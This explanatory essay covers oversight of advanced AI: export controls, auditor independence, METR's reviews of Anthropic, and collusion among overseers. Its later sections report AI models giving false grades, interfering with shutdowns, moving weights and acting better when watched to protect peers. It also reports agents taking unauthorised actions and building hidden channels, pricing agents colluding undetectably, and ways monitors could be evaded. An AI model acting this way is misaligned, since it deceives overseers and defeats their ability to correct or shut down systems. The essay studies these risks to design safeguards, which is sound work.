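The United States has the most power over AI chips and models. It already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, although it allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. In December 2026, Congress came close to banning sales of the newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The US government's power over models grew quickly in the summer of 2026. An executive order of June 2 announced a voluntary programme for the most capable models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after the government agreed. In *The Trump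 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one creates it.

The government completed the framework for this programme in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as involuntary approval, so this view is not confined to one side of American politics.

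The European Commission can restrict access to a large market, but it does not control the supply of chips. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore make a foreign company choose between complying and losing the EU market.

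China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical information infrastructure. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also covers chip design and large computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Public consultation closed on November 15, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16.

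### Shared control or separate controls?

These powers overlap in places. Suppose the grid is in Europe and its AI system comes from an American company. Washington could cut off foreign users, as it did briefly in June, and the Commission could restrict the system's sale in the EU, so either could stop the grid from using the system at all. If the grid's operator turned to a Chinese supplier instead, Beijing might refuse to export an agent built for critical infrastructure.

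But none of these governments would check what the system proposes to do to the grid, and a company does not need their joint agreement to train a more powerful model. If an American company trains one in the United States and uses it only internally, neither the Commission nor China can stop it by withholding approval. The arrangement consists mostly of separate national controls on what enters or leaves each government's territory.

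Rivalry between governments does not make them good overseers of each other. Each wants to know about the other's dangerous models, but also wants to hide its own and stay ahead. An American ban on chip sales to China limits what China can build, but it does not show whether American models are safe. Over time, the ban may also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, and Sastry and colleagues warn that separate supply chains would make compute harder to govern.

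The nearest thing to shared oversight is a modest arrangement between the United States and China. In September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, AsiaOne reports. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. An incident channel lets each country warn the other about an accident, but it gives neither the right to inspect the other's data centres or stop its training runs.

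### The smaller states

Countries without advanced chips or leading models have the most to lose from separate controls. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the American ban on foreigners using Fable 5 chaotic. Any foreign hospital or grid operator that depended on the model would have had no vote on the ban. A consortium might not help these countries much, because in the example with five members, the two smallest together cannot block a decision even when the threshold is 80.

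Petrie and colleagues reply that chips that enforce common rules would bind powerful countries too. A small state might put more trust in a promise that a large state cannot break alone than in one that the large state can withdraw next year. The leading country could also place its model on sealed chips in the smaller state. The smaller state could then use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

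Expiring licences weaken this reassurance. If the chips need a new licence every three months, a group that can block the licence can switch them off by doing nothing. Petrie and Aarne suggest a basic set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which a chip would always run, though perhaps more slowly. But nobody could then repair a security flaw in those rules without the owner's cooperation. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the arrangement by producing ones without the mechanism, which most small states cannot do.

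### The chip makers

Manufacturers object to extra requirements on their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require advanced chips' locations to be checked through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

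If Foster is right, the industry has overstated how hard it is to track chips. That is weak evidence about flexHEGs, because roughly locating a chip is much easier than checking what it computes and resisting a government that wants to break in. Manufacturers also have a better argument than cost, which is that any mechanism that can switch chips off remotely gives hackers, or a misaligned AI system, a valuable target. The flexHEG design keeps the part that destroys the chip separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The licence system would still need protection, since a flaw in it could stop thousands of chips at once.

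### The fear of concentrated state power

Some people fear governments more than AI companies. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that control over compute could help governments suppress dissent or protect favoured firms. Conner argues, for example, that as long as the American framework stays secret, an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the opposition. He wants Congress to grant the government a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a right for Congress to override the decision. This would divide control inside one country, without waiting for an international agreement.

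Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be badly abused. They would require several major states to approve every rule, so that no government could use the system for its own political ends. This should stop rules that help one state at another's expense, but it would do less to stop rules that all the major states like, such as restrictions on tools that help their citizens avoid surveillance. Petrie and colleagues also suggest using the chips only to verify claims, not to enforce rules. This would give governments no new means of coercion, but they could still break their promises.

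Even perfect monitoring of this kind could reveal only the computation. If an AI system searches the grid's software for weaknesses, the chips may perform the same operations whether it plans to repair them or exploit them. Control over compute can help determine who may build and run such a system, but someone still has to judge what it proposes.

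## Who should choose and pay the overseers?

If the grid company hires its outside auditor and decides each year whether to renew the contract, an auditor who objects to many changes may lose the work to one who objects to few. This conflict of interest arises whenever the company prefers auditors who cause it less trouble, even if no one is bribed.

Some invented figures show how strong the pressure could be. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor $30,000 more than a superficial one, and an auditor who reports a serious fault has a 40% chance of losing a client worth $200,000 in future fees. Finding and reporting the fault then costs the auditor $30,000 in extra work and, on average, $80,000 in lost business. A purely self-interested auditor will do it only if someone checks the audits and punishes false reports, so that

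chance of a check × penalty > extra cost of a thorough audit + chance of losing the client × value of the client

If the regulator repeats one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty has to be more than $550,000. If the company had no say in who audited it, the last term would disappear and a penalty over $150,000 would be enough.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from factories. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran there with Rohini Pande, covering 473 plants. A random half of the plants kept the old system.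 For the rest, the experiment changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- Each plant got an auditor at random and could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported.
- Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully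 under the new one while still misreporting under the old, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The calculation above suggests that random assignment and repeat checks depend on each other. Random assignment removes the fear of losing a client, but an auditor can still save money by doing superficial work. Repeat checks discourage superficial work, but they require very heavy penalties if honest auditors lose clients.

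Pollution is also easier to check than most of what an AI auditor has to judge. A second team of engineers can put a probe in the same chimney and get nearly the same number. But if two auditors disagree about whether a change to the grid software gives the AI system too much authority, the regulator may not be able to tell whether one was careless or they hold different views.

### Lenders that chose their regulator

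Public overseers can compete for clients too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American lender could choose among several federal and state regulators by changing its type of licence. One of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), got its income from fees charged to the lenders it supervised, so it lost money whenever one left. It presented itself to executives at Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, as less antagonistic than their existing regulator, and Countrywide switched to it in March 2007.

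The OTS's largest client was Washington Mutual, whose fees provided 12–15% of the agency's income. A Senate inquiry later found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the agency had not forced it to improve its lending. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Two years later, Congress voted to abolish the OTS.

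Countrywide had already made most of its bad loans when it switched regulators, so the new one did not cause them. The case mainly shows what a troubled lender looks for in an overseer. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues later found better evidence on leniency itself by studying banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers attributed the difference to the state examiners' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. They found no sign that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in the industry. Overseers can therefore be lenient for reasons unrelated to fees, but a bank that can choose its overseer can still pick the lenient one.

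### Private verifiers for AI

Several proposals would create a similar market for AI oversight. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private firms, usually called independent verification organisations, to compete to certify AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a related proposal by Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology and competition would push them to improve.

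The most ambitious bill is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Anthropic drafted its own version, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges Anthropic's version stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He does not think it is clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

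States have gone slightly further. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation, but it failed in this year's session. Connecticut passed a law this spring that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

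In all the main versions, the developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished on the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) website, calls this a key design flaw. Competition makes firms better at providing what their customers want, and a developer with a launch date may mostly want a quick certificate. A liability shield like California's would make that certificate more valuable.

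Supporters can answer that the government would withdraw the licence of any verifier that certified dangerous systems. But to identify these verifiers, the government would have to repeat some of their audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It would then need much of the expertise that private verifiers were meant to supply. Repeating a sample takes far fewer experts than auditing everyone, so the scheme could still save effort, but it can't replace public expertise entirely.

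The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to look carefully even though the developer is its customer. This works less well for the largest disasters. If a policy covers the first $1 billion of damage and a blackout would cost $10 billion, a 1% chance of a blackout costs the insurer $10 million on average and everyone else $90 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to demand a precaution that cost it $20 million, even though it would be well worth the money. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and they have few AI disasters to learn from.

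### Who writes the test?

Even a fully independent auditor may achieve little if the company decides what counts as passing. Auditors in Gujarat lied about whether plants met a pollution limit that the plants had not set, whereas AI developers mostly set their own limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, includes changes to two of the company's thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons.

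A shared standard would at least stop each company from choosing its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an industry standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to coordinate testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Antitrust law may limit what the planned body can do.

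Common tests would make results easier to compare. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that comparison is difficult now because evaluators use inconsistent methods. But the three developers that wrote the standard would also have to meet it, and they could favour tests their own models pass easily. They could also narrow what evaluators examine. Solaiman points out that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss what it can do with the software around it. A standard for the grid could have the same gap if it covered the AI model but not the tools that let it change the grid's settings.

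Public rules can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to cover too little to have changed employers' behavior much.

### What may evaluators publish?

An evaluator inside an AI company will learn the company's secrets. Anthropic's Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes people familiar with the negotiations who say both companies sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators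 embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The worry is reasonable, but an evaluator may need valuable secrets to judge the risk. If a new training method makes a model much more capable, for example, the evaluator needs to know the details of that method.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR two days after the Reuters story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the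 government and a bank cannot make them leave.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard more easily than the operational part, because its team relies on Anthropic for every document it sees. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but its partnership with Anthropic to sell services that use Claude gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

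### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's published work on Anthropic shows what an evaluator can achieve on such terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI systems automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about the risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise its public report afterwards.

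The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, examined the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes where the stakes are high. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, without the wider access that Anthropic announced that month. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

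The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review corrects the overly favourable impression the public report gave, but its readers cannot examine the examples themselves.

In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave the evaluators test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

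The public and private versions of the August report also differed on the speed-up. The public version put it at less than a factor of two. The private version added that the true figure might plausibly be above two, and METR calculated from its data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR acknowledged that the redactions made readers rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them.

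METR broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk each time, perhaps because the risk was low. But an evaluator that wanted to keep its access might also soften its verdicts, and the verdicts alone cannot rule this out. METR did publish embarrassing criticisms in May without losing the relationship, and it got more access in October. Another company might react differently, and so might Anthropic if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep running.

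### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. It worked in Gujarat partly because the state had many auditors able to do the same job. But few organisations can evaluate the most powerful AI systems, and fewer will be available if an evaluator may work inside only one company at a time. Random assignment would also sometimes give a developer a team that needed months to learn its systems. With fixed, non-renewable terms of perhaps three years, those months would take up less of the evaluator's time, and the evaluator could not win a renewal by being lenient.

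Pooled funding would stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Each company might pay a levy in proportion to the computing power it uses, and a public body would pay the evaluators from the proceeds. The Office of Thrift Supervision was also funded by compulsory fees, though, so a levy does little good if companies can still switch overseers. Whoever runs the pool also gains power, and could cut funding to an evaluator whose findings embarrass the government. Fixing the budget in law for several years would make this harder.

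A legal right of access would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. METR could then demand to test an unreleased model instead of waiting to be invited. But each person given access could leak a secret or have a laptop stolen, and some of the secrets could help people build weapons. Companies can also obstruct an evaluator by answering slowly, so the right would need deadlines and someone to enforce them.

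A right to publish carries the same risk of leaks, but evaluators would not have to publish everything. They could send their full findings to a regulator and a redacted version to the public. If the company and the evaluator disagreed about a redaction, an independent arbiter could decide whether the passage fell into an agreed category. This would put little burden on an honest company beyond having to trust one more person with its secrets. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence.

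All of these remedies shift power from the company to a public body, which may have its own reasons to prefer a lenient auditor. For example, a grid regulator that has publicly approved an AI system will look foolish if the auditor finds a serious fault in it. A random draw protects against favouritism by the regulator as well as the company, as long as the regulator cannot quietly decide which auditors are in the draw.

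## When would the overseers collude?

Random assignment stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but the company can still collude with the auditor it gets by making a deal. The auditor and the regulator can also collude by protecting each other. Collusion can rest on an explicit deal or happen without any communication between the parties.

| | Explicit deal | No communication |
|---|---|---|
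| An overseer and the AI system | The system offers the monitor a favour for passing a harmful change | The monitor passes the change to save the system from being shut down |
| Two overseers | The auditor and the regulator agree to hide a fault they both let through | Each stops criticising the other after noticing that the other never criticises it |

Two overseers who both miss a flaw are not colluding, though an outsider may struggle to tell whether they missed it or hid it. A reward can tempt a colluder to speak up, but it can't get an overseer to report a flaw they haven't noticed.

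### The price of silence

Suppose that hiding a fault in the grid's AI system is worth $100,000 to the company, and that any overseer who knows about the fault can expose it. Each overseer wants $40,000 to stay silent. Bribing two overseers costs $80,000, so the company gains $20,000. Bribing three would cost $120,000, so the company would do better to admit the fault.

The third overseer makes this difference only if it must be bribed to stay silent. The company already owns its monitor, so on the grid it has to pay only the auditor and the regulator, and hiding the fault is profitable again. Outsiders may also stay silent without a bribe. A regulator that publicly approved the AI system shares the company's interest in hiding the system's faults, and so does an auditor who hopes for more work from the company.

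Threats, like bribes, can lead overseers to collude. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked thirty people whether they would report a misaligned AI system that threatened to make them suffer later. Seventeen percent said they would not. The survey was tiny, and trained officials might answer differently.

Adding overseers is an expensive defence when the stakes are high. If hiding the fault were worth $1 million, making the bribes unprofitable would take 26 overseers. Raising the bribe each overseer would demand may be cheaper. In the original example, a $15,000 reward for exposing the fault would raise that bribe to $55,000, making it unprofitable to bribe even two overseers.

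### Cooperation without a deal

No court will enforce a bribe, so the company has to trust that the overseers won't take the money and report the fault anyway. Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can build trust more easily, and they may collude without a bribe.

Suppose the auditor and the regulator each save $10,000 a month in effort and embarrassment as long as neither exposes the other's mistakes. Either could gain $30,000 once by exposing the other, but the other would retaliate and the monthly savings would stop. If they expect to work together for more than three months, both do better by keeping quiet. They can reach this arrangement just by watching each other.

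AI systems can cooperate in the same way. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents tended to keep prices above the competitive level without making any deal, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another AI model that read their reasoning could not detect the difference. A regulator who reads an AI overseer's reasoning might likewise find no sign of collusion.

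A simulated market leaves out much that could disrupt this cooperation, such as uncertain demand and new competitors. The researchers reply that real markets also have features that help cooperation, such as a stable set of competitors who meet repeatedly. Three overseers who review every change to the same grid also have that feature.

### Splitting what the regulators know

Splitting oversight can also make capture harder by limiting what each overseer knows. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that when regulators all put their own interests first, dividing tasks and information among them can limit their power to make corrupt deals and leave the public better off.

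Suppose that silence about a fault is worth $100,000 to the company if a large contract depends on the software and $40,000 if only a small one does. The two cases are equally likely. An overseer who knows about both the fault and the contract can demand almost $100,000 when the contract is large. The government doesn't know how large the contract is, so it has to offer a $100,000 reward to be sure of an honest report.

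If the auditor looks for faults and only the regulator sees the contracts, the auditor no longer knows how much the company would pay for silence. The company would accept a demand for just under $40,000 in either case. An auditor who wants to be sure of a deal would demand no more than that, so a $40,000 reward is enough to keep the auditor honest.

But the auditor might gamble and demand almost $100,000. The company would agree half the time, so the auditor would get about $50,000 on average, even if it got nothing after a refusal. The $40,000 reward would then be too small. Laffont and Martimort's result needs the assumption that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its circumstances. With that assumption, the result holds for various company preferences and orders of events.

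The assumption is plausible for people, because a refused demand gives the company evidence of a crime. An AI monitor that did not fear punishment would have less reason to be careful. In the example, the auditor and the regulator must also not share their information with each other. If the regulator tells the auditor how large the contract is, the auditor can demand as much as a single overseer could.

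### Do two officials resist bribes better than one?

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in Munich. One player could send an official a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it could then do the briber a favour or keep the money and do nothing in return. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a donation to charity. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds.

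In a bribery experiment, some bribers faced one official and others faced two who had to agree. If two officials disagreed twice, they could chat for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect. Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs would have completed about 6% if their members had been as honest as the single officials and had decided independently. Instead, pairs completed 42% when they shared the bribe and 47% when each official received the full amount.

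An official who keeps a bribe without returning the favour gains in that round, but the briber may stop paying. Pairs of officials seemed better at keeping a profitable relationship going, and Schikora found that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others in their messages. A briber could therefore rely more on two officials than on one.

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany. German women were the only exception. But Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) found some support for the principle when they applied it to the people paying the bribe. Two bribers who could not communicate both had to agree to pay. This requirement made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

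Communication might explain the conflicting results. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compared pairs of officials who could chat with pairs who could not. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes either way. Both members of a pair accepted the bribe 25% of the time when they could not chat, as expected if they decided independently, and 41% of the time when they could. By the earlier formula for joint misses, chatting raised the correlation between their decisions from about zero to almost 0.6. The evidence is weak because it comes from a student's seminar paper and the 177 participants played for snacks, but it suggests that talking mainly helped officials agree rather than making them more corrupt.

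The effect may also grow with time. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a review of experiments with 10,923 participants, found that people lie more when their partners lie, and that lying increases as a task goes on. It also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field, so the Munich figures may overstate the danger outside the laboratory.

In the experiments with paired officials, both officials had the same job and profited from the same deal, and neither could earn anything by exposing the other. The results are therefore evidence against adding a second official with the same interests as the first, but they don't show that an auditor who earns a bonus for catching the regulator would collude.

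### Would AI overseers cooperate against us?

Collusion might be harder for AI overseers than for people, or much easier. In an essay published on AI Prospects, Eric Drexler lists conditions that make collusion fragile: the plan involves many participants and fails if one of them defects; the participants have different histories and goals, few ways to communicate, and little knowledge of the wider situation; and each makes one-off decisions instead of dealing with the same partners repeatedly.

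Drexler thinks good engineering provides most of these conditions anyway. A developer who wants reliable advice will ask several different systems for plans, have other systems criticise the plans, and give each system only the information its task requires. People then choose a plan, and specialised systems carry it out. Drexler expects this to work even if the systems are superintelligent and none is trustworthy.

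Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems with different goals to reach an agreement with each other that leaves humans out (points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to think powerful AI would kill everyone). He argues that humans could not take part in such agreements because they cannot reason reliably about the systems' code.

They disagree partly about whether many systems would really be separate. A developer can copy a model a thousand times, and the copies have the same goals and much the same history. If one copy would stay silent without a bribe, the others probably would too, so a thousand copies may be no harder to corrupt than one. Drexler's argument needs systems that differ in ways that make them less likely to collude, which is hard to achieve when a few companies build most of the leading models.

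The argument also depends on at least one system preferring to report a conspiracy rather than join it. Suppose people offer a reward of 10 units for a report, while a successful conspiracy would give each member 50. If members of a failed conspiracy get nothing, a purely selfish system should report whenever it thinks the conspiracy has less than a one-in-five chance of success. Drexler's design lowers that chance, but both the chance and the reward for success rise if the systems become much more capable than the people watching them.

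Even a system that wants to collude must trust the others. Human conspirators often betray each other, but Yudkowsky thinks that advanced systems could reason about each other's code and verify each other's commitments. A system that designs a dangerous machine could commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker could work this out for itself, the two could collude without exchanging messages, so Drexler's limits on communication would not stop them.

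No AI system is known to be able to do this. Today's models consist of billions of numbers that neither people nor other models can fully interpret, and a system would also have to verify that the code it examined was the code actually running. Better tools could remove some of these obstacles. For example, hardware that lets governments prove to each other which software a chip is running might give AI systems the same assurance.

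Developers may not provide the other conditions either. AI agents are often more useful when they remember past work and can talk to each other, so keeping them separate costs money. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents had built an unauthorised message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another.

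Drexler makes a good case that a careful developer could make collusion difficult, but not that developers will be careful. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far more capable than those whose cooperation anyone has measured. Both may be right at different levels of ability, in which case Drexler's methods would work for a time and then fail, perhaps without warning.

### Watchdogs for AI systems

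Clymer and colleagues propose a version of Drexler's idea that they call coup-proofing, after the methods governments use to prevent coups. In their scheme, some AI systems are workers and others are watchdogs. A watchdog gets a reward for showing convincingly that a worker or another watchdog tried to do something unacceptable, and a penalty for an unjustified accusation.

The aim is to make misbehaviour a bad bet. If *P* is the probability of being caught, a system should behave when

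value of behaving > (1 − *P*) × value of getting away with it + *P* × value of being caught

Suppose a system receives 0.9 for behaving, 1 for misbehaving without being caught, and 0 for being caught. It should behave if its chance of being caught is above 10%. One monitor that catches 3% of attempts is not enough. Four such monitors would be enough if they worked independently, because together they would catch 11.5% of attempts, but four identical copies would still catch only 3%.

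Clymer and colleagues say the scheme could fail if people can't tell a true accusation from a false one, or if the watchdogs cooperate with the workers to earn higher rewards. They suggest training the systems to have unrelated goals and arranging the work so that many systems would have to cooperate to cause harm.

They rate coup-proofing as highly practical, but only moderately strong and moderately suitable for more powerful systems. The calculation works only if developers know the systems' preferences. A system that valued success at 100 instead of 1 would misbehave unless *P* was above 99.1%. A strongly superhuman system might also avoid the penalties altogether.

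### Models that protected other models

AI models have already protected each other in experiments without being asked to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Yujin Potter and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In most tests, a model had to grade another AI agent whose work was designed to fail, and an honest grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. In others, the model managed files on a server that held the agent's weights.

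The model learned from a file or a memory summary how well it had worked with the other agent. The record gave a good partner a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They gave false grades, interfered with the shutdown, moved the weights, or behaved better when they thought someone was watching. Some, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also refused openly, sometimes on the grounds that the shutdown would be unethical. Models protected even partners they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected good ones more often. The highest rate was 99%, which was not typical.

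*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the study with five of the models. The direction of the effect was the same in most tests, but the size varied. Rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran its original set-up on Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

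The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models it tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI agent. This makes it less likely that the models were siding with AI systems against people, and more likely that they were lenient towards anyone with a lot to lose. Nobody yet knows the cause. The tests were also artificial, and another AI model did much of the scoring.

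The monitor's motive may not matter much for the grid. If the monitor lets a harmful change through to save the AI system from a shutdown, the failure is the same whether it acts from loyalty or pity. In the bribery example, the company gets the monitor's silence without paying for it.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding each model's identity from the models that judge it. This is easy to do, but removing names may not be enough. Since models protected each other more when they had a good working history, the operator should hide that history as well. The monitor could still recognise a familiar style, and Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. It may be better not to tell the monitor what will happen to the system after a bad grade.

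### Measures borrowed from human institutions

Governments have long experience in fighting collusion among people. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) group the methods governments use into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and look for a version of each that would work for AI systems.

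Sanctions make collusion less profitable. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. An AI system can't pay a fine, but its operator can lower its rewards in training, take away some of its tools, or remove it from the work. In one simulation of AI pricing agents, a large enough penalty for setting prices above the market average nearly eliminated collusion. But every price was visible in the simulation, whereas an operator cannot easily tell when a monitor has kept quiet about a fault.

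Leniency programmes try to solve this by giving each colluder a reason to confess before the others do. The truck maker MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Suppose the auditor and the regulator have both hidden a fault, and the first to confess goes free while the other pays $100,000. If the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator will confess first, staying silent costs at least $30,000 on average, while confessing immediately costs nothing. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents similar immunity and using separate agents whose only task is to report collusion. Immunity would do little to deter a monitor that protects another system without any agreement, because that monitor has no partner who might confess first.

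Market design removes the opportunity to collude. Sealed-bid auctions are safer than open ones because a bidder can break a secret agreement without the others noticing in time to retaliate. The grid's overseers could likewise submit sealed verdicts before they talk, which fits Horten's result. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that it is better to hear people with opposed interests one after another in public. The operator could do both by collecting sealed verdicts first and then holding a public hearing.

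New competitors can also break up cooperation. Before 2012, the three French mobile operators all avoided selling cheap plans. After a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market, all three launched low-cost brands. Bringing in a new auditor from time to time might have a similar effect on the grid. So might rotating staff, which many agencies do to stop officials from adopting the outlook of the industry they regulate. Rotation also gives overseers less time to benefit from mutual silence. The operator could get part of this benefit by clearing an AI monitor's memory, but the monitor would still have the same tendencies.

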